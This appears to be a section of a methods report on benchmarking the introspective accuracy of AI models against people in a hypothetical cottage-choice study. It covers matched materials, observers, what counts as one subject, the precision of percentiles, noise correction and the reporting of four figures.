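In *CogGym*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a system that turns a single description of an experiment into both a web page for people and a prompt for models. The cottage researchers could use something similar to keep the instructions, options and questions the same for both. They should also invent new cottages instead of reusing published materials. When Wu and colleagues showed Gemini 3.1 Pro anonymised materials from 175 published experiments, it named the exact paper for 29 of them. Its answers were not significantly closer to people's on the experiments whose titles it came closer to naming, but inventing new cottages is an easy way to remove any doubt about whether recognising the materials affects the results.

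Identical wording is not always fair. NAAIMES says scoring should always be the same, but evaluators may need to adapt prompts to find out what a model can do. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites research by Hu and Frank in which the extra demands of a task hid what models could do. People benefit from changes in wording too. Participants in the first homes study found the questions about the direction of their preferences confusing, so Morris and colleagues rewrote them for the later studies. The cottage researchers could use spare cottages to try out their questions on both people and models, then settle the wording before the real test.

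| Part of the test | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Choices | 10 for practice, then 200 | Same |
| Told in advance that they will report their weights | Yes | Yes |
| Reports in each session | One | One |
| Ways of choosing that researchers fit to the choices | Textbook method and shortcuts | Same |
| Score | One correlation across nine attributes | Same |
| Examples of correct reports | None | None |
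| Record of earlier choices | Memory only | None in one version, complete in another |

The last row is the hardest to match, because people remember some of their choices, whereas a model has either the full record or none. Testing the model with and without the record would at least show how much the record matters, though testing without it is the better measure of introspection.

If researchers test a model that has practised self-report, some people should practise too. They could first choose between bicycles, report how much each feature mattered to their choices, and see how far off their reports were, before moving on to choices between cottages.

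The researchers also have to decide how to treat people who choose by price alone and get a perfect score by saying so. If the model weighs several attributes, they should publish a second percentile that compares it only with people who also weighed several.

A model's tastes in cottages might also be so ordinary that it could describe them by guessing what most people want. To rule out such guessing, another version of the study could give every participant, including the model, 50 examples of choices made by an invented character with random weights. Participants would then choose for that character and report the weights they were using. People would no longer be reporting their own preferences, but neither they nor the model could succeed by common sense alone.

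### Choosing the observers

Each person needs an observer, as in the homes study, and so does the model. A different model of similar ability would be a better observer than another copy of the same model, because the copy has the same preferences and might describe its own.

If the observer sees all of the choices, it could reproduce the ground truth by fitting weights to them, just as the researchers do. The researchers can avoid this by fitting the weights to the odd-numbered choices and showing the observer only the even-numbered ones. The cottage study has 200 choices per session so that 100 are left for the ground truth, because simulations by Morris and colleagues suggested that measuring one person's weights requires a large number of choices.

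The researchers could also use a regression on the even-numbered choices as an observer. It would work the same way for people and the model, whereas a human observer and a model observer may differ in skill. A subject who is more accurate than the regression probably knows something that her choices don't reveal. But a subject who is less accurate may still have introspected, since few people could match a regression on 100 choices.

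### What counts as one subject?

Each person is one subject, but a model can produce thousands of reports, and researchers can also tell it to play different people. Running a model 237 times is therefore not equivalent to testing 237 people.

Brousse and Radpour (2026), in *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models*, asked 108 people and Llama 3.3 70B to rate someone's ability from 1 to 5, based on sentences containing "even" or "only". People's ratings for the "only" sentences averaged 4.31. The model gave these sentences a 5 in all 20 runs of each prompt, even at a temperature of 1.0. In a follow-up on some of the sentences, temperatures as high as 2.0 made little difference. The researchers conclude that a model's runs vary around one fixed judgment, while people vary because they interpret the sentences differently.

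Wu and colleagues found that repeated runs of GPT-5.2 had 72% of the variability found among people, compared with 38% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10% for Claude Opus. But even if a model's runs varied as much as people do, they would be more like one person taking the test repeatedly than a sample of different people.

*A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) is closer to this view, because it treats each model as an individual and 100 runs as repeated tests. However, it uses the variance across those runs to measure the model's test-retest reliability. For people, that reliability is usually a correlation, which depends on how much they differ from one another and can't be calculated for a single subject. A model could also give the same wrong report 100 times, so low variance isn't evidence of accuracy.

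Giving the model different personas doesn't solve the problem. If researchers ask it to choose cottages as a retired teacher, then as a student, and so on for 100 characters, they have given one model 100 tasks. The average is a more precise estimate of how well that model reports its weights, but the spread shows how its accuracy varies between characters, not between minds. The 100 characters in the Macbeth experiment should be counted in the same way.

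Using many different models gives a more varied sample, but not necessarily a human-like one. *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (2025) tested 34 models in 45 configurations on listing words that begin with a given letter. Many produced a plausible average number of words, but no model or mixture of models reproduced the full range of human responses.

It is also unclear what population a group of models would represent. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated that differences between its six models accounted for 49% of the variance in recognition accuracy but only 4% of the variance in ratings of how related things were. It notes that six models are too few for precise estimates. Models also have a lot in common. Wu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to match or differ from people on the same experiments.

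In the cottage study, the subject should be one named version of a model with fixed settings. If the researchers test five models, they should publish a separate rank for each.

### How precise is a percentile?

If researchers know a model's score exactly, the standard error of its percentile depends on the true proportion p of people who score below it and the number of people tested, n:

standard error = √[p(1 − p) / n]

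With 50 people and a model near the median, this is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) = 0.07, or 7 percentage points.

| People tested | Standard error near the median | Near the 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 13 points | 8 points |
| 50 | 7 points | 4 points |
| 237 | 3 points | 2 points |

A 95% range extends about two standard errors either way. With 50 people, a model that seems to be at the median could be anywhere from about the 36th to the 64th percentile. The first row is included because *STREAM (ChemBio)* has a sample report with a baseline of 15 experts. A group that small may help judge whether a model is far above or below experts, but not where it ranks among them.

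The model's own score is uncertain too. Suppose people's scores have a standard deviation of 0.25 and the model's score has a standard error of 0.05. For a model near the median, that makes its percentile rank uncertain by about 8 points. Including the uncertainty from sampling people, the total is about 11 points with 50 people and 9 points with 237. Recruiting hundreds more people would barely help unless the researchers also measured the model more precisely.

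The cottage researchers should test the model on many new sets of cottages, with the attributes in different orders, because repeating the same questions is not enough. When Wu and colleagues increased the number of runs of Gemma 4 26B from 5 to 50, the 95% range for its similarity to people barely changed, from 0.43–0.55 to 0.42–0.54. More runs could not reduce the remaining uncertainty, which came from the choice of experiments. NIST, the US standards agency, has shown how statistical models can separate differences between test questions from differences between AI models, and estimate the uncertainty more efficiently than simpler methods.

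### Correcting for noise in people's scores

Suppose people average 0.55 in one session, with a standard deviation of 0.25, and the model averages 0.80 over many sets of cottages. The model is then one standard deviation above the human mean, which is the 84th percentile if people's scores follow a bell curve.

But some of the spread in people's scores is noise. If their scores from the two sessions correlate at 0.4, which is close to the reliability of M-ratios, only 40% of the variance reflects stable differences between them. The standard deviation of their true scores, meaning the averages they would get over many sessions, is:

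0.25 × √0.4 = 0.16

The model is 0.25 above the mean, which is 1.58 of these smaller standard deviations, or about the 94th percentile of true ability. It would outscore 84% of people if each took the test once, but averaged over many tests it would be more accurate than 94% of them.

Luck probably helped a woman who scores 0.80 in a single session, so she should not get the same correction. With a reliability of 0.4, the best estimate of her true score is 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.65, which is around the 74th percentile. The model ranks higher with the same score because researchers have tested it so many times that luck has almost no effect on its score.

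The correction also lowers the percentile rank of weak models. A model that averages 0.30, which is 0.25 below the human mean, would fall from the 16th percentile to the 6th.

These calculations assume that people's true scores and the noise both follow bell curves, that the noise is equally large for everyone and unrelated to ability, and that people's abilities did not change between sessions. They also assume that the researchers know the human mean and the reliability exactly. Some of these assumptions are doubtful for weight accuracy, because scores can't exceed 1 and people who use a single attribute cluster at that limit. In the first homes study, no model could have scored 0.25 above the human mean of 0.80. With real data, the researchers would need a statistical model that accounts for the limit.

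The corrected percentile also depends on the reliability estimate. With 237 people, an observed correlation of 0.4 between sessions is compatible with a true correlation between about 0.29 and 0.50. That range alone would put the model anywhere from the 92nd to the 97th percentile, so researchers should always publish the uncorrected percentile next to the corrected one. They could also reduce the noise by averaging each person's two sessions, which would raise the reliability from 0.4 to about 0.57.

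### Reporting four figures

The researchers could report four separate figures, because no single number can show how accurate the model is, how it compares with people, whether it has privileged access and whether it is good enough for a particular job. The results below are invented, and the requirement comes from a booking company that wants to show customers the model's reasons for recommending a cottage.

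| Figure | Result |
|---|---|
| Weight accuracy | 0.80 (95% range 0.74 to 0.86) |
| Percentile among 237 American adults | 84th (77th to 91st); 94th after correction for noise |
| Margin over an observer | 0.05 for the model; 0.20 for people |
| Requirement for this use | At least 0.90; not met |

This model describes its own choices more accurately than most people describe theirs, but another model could describe this model's choices almost as well just by observing them. The company should not use the model's explanations yet.

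The weight accuracy of 0.80 could make the test look harder than it was, because a model with ordinary tastes might get that score by describing a typical holidaymaker. A correlation also ignores errors in the overall level of the ratings, so the researchers should publish the average gap between reported and fitted weights as well.

A percentile can make a small difference look large. If most people scored between 0.78 and 0.82, a model could move from near the bottom to near the top by scoring 0.04 higher. The percentile also applies only to American adults, and the same score might rank quite differently among travel agents.

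A subject's margin over the observer depends on the observer's skill, so a weak observer can make almost any subject look introspective. A small margin may only mean that the subject's preferences were obvious. If an observer scores 0.95, even perfect self-knowledge can add only 0.05. Readers therefore need the observers' scores as well as the margins, and the regression's scores for both people and the model.

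A requirement can look more objective than it is, especially if someone chose it after seeing the results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to explain their thresholds and say whether they set them before or after running the test. The booking company should also check that it is testing the right ability, because the study measured how well the model reports its own preferences, while the company needs to know how well the model explains recommendations to customers with different preferences.
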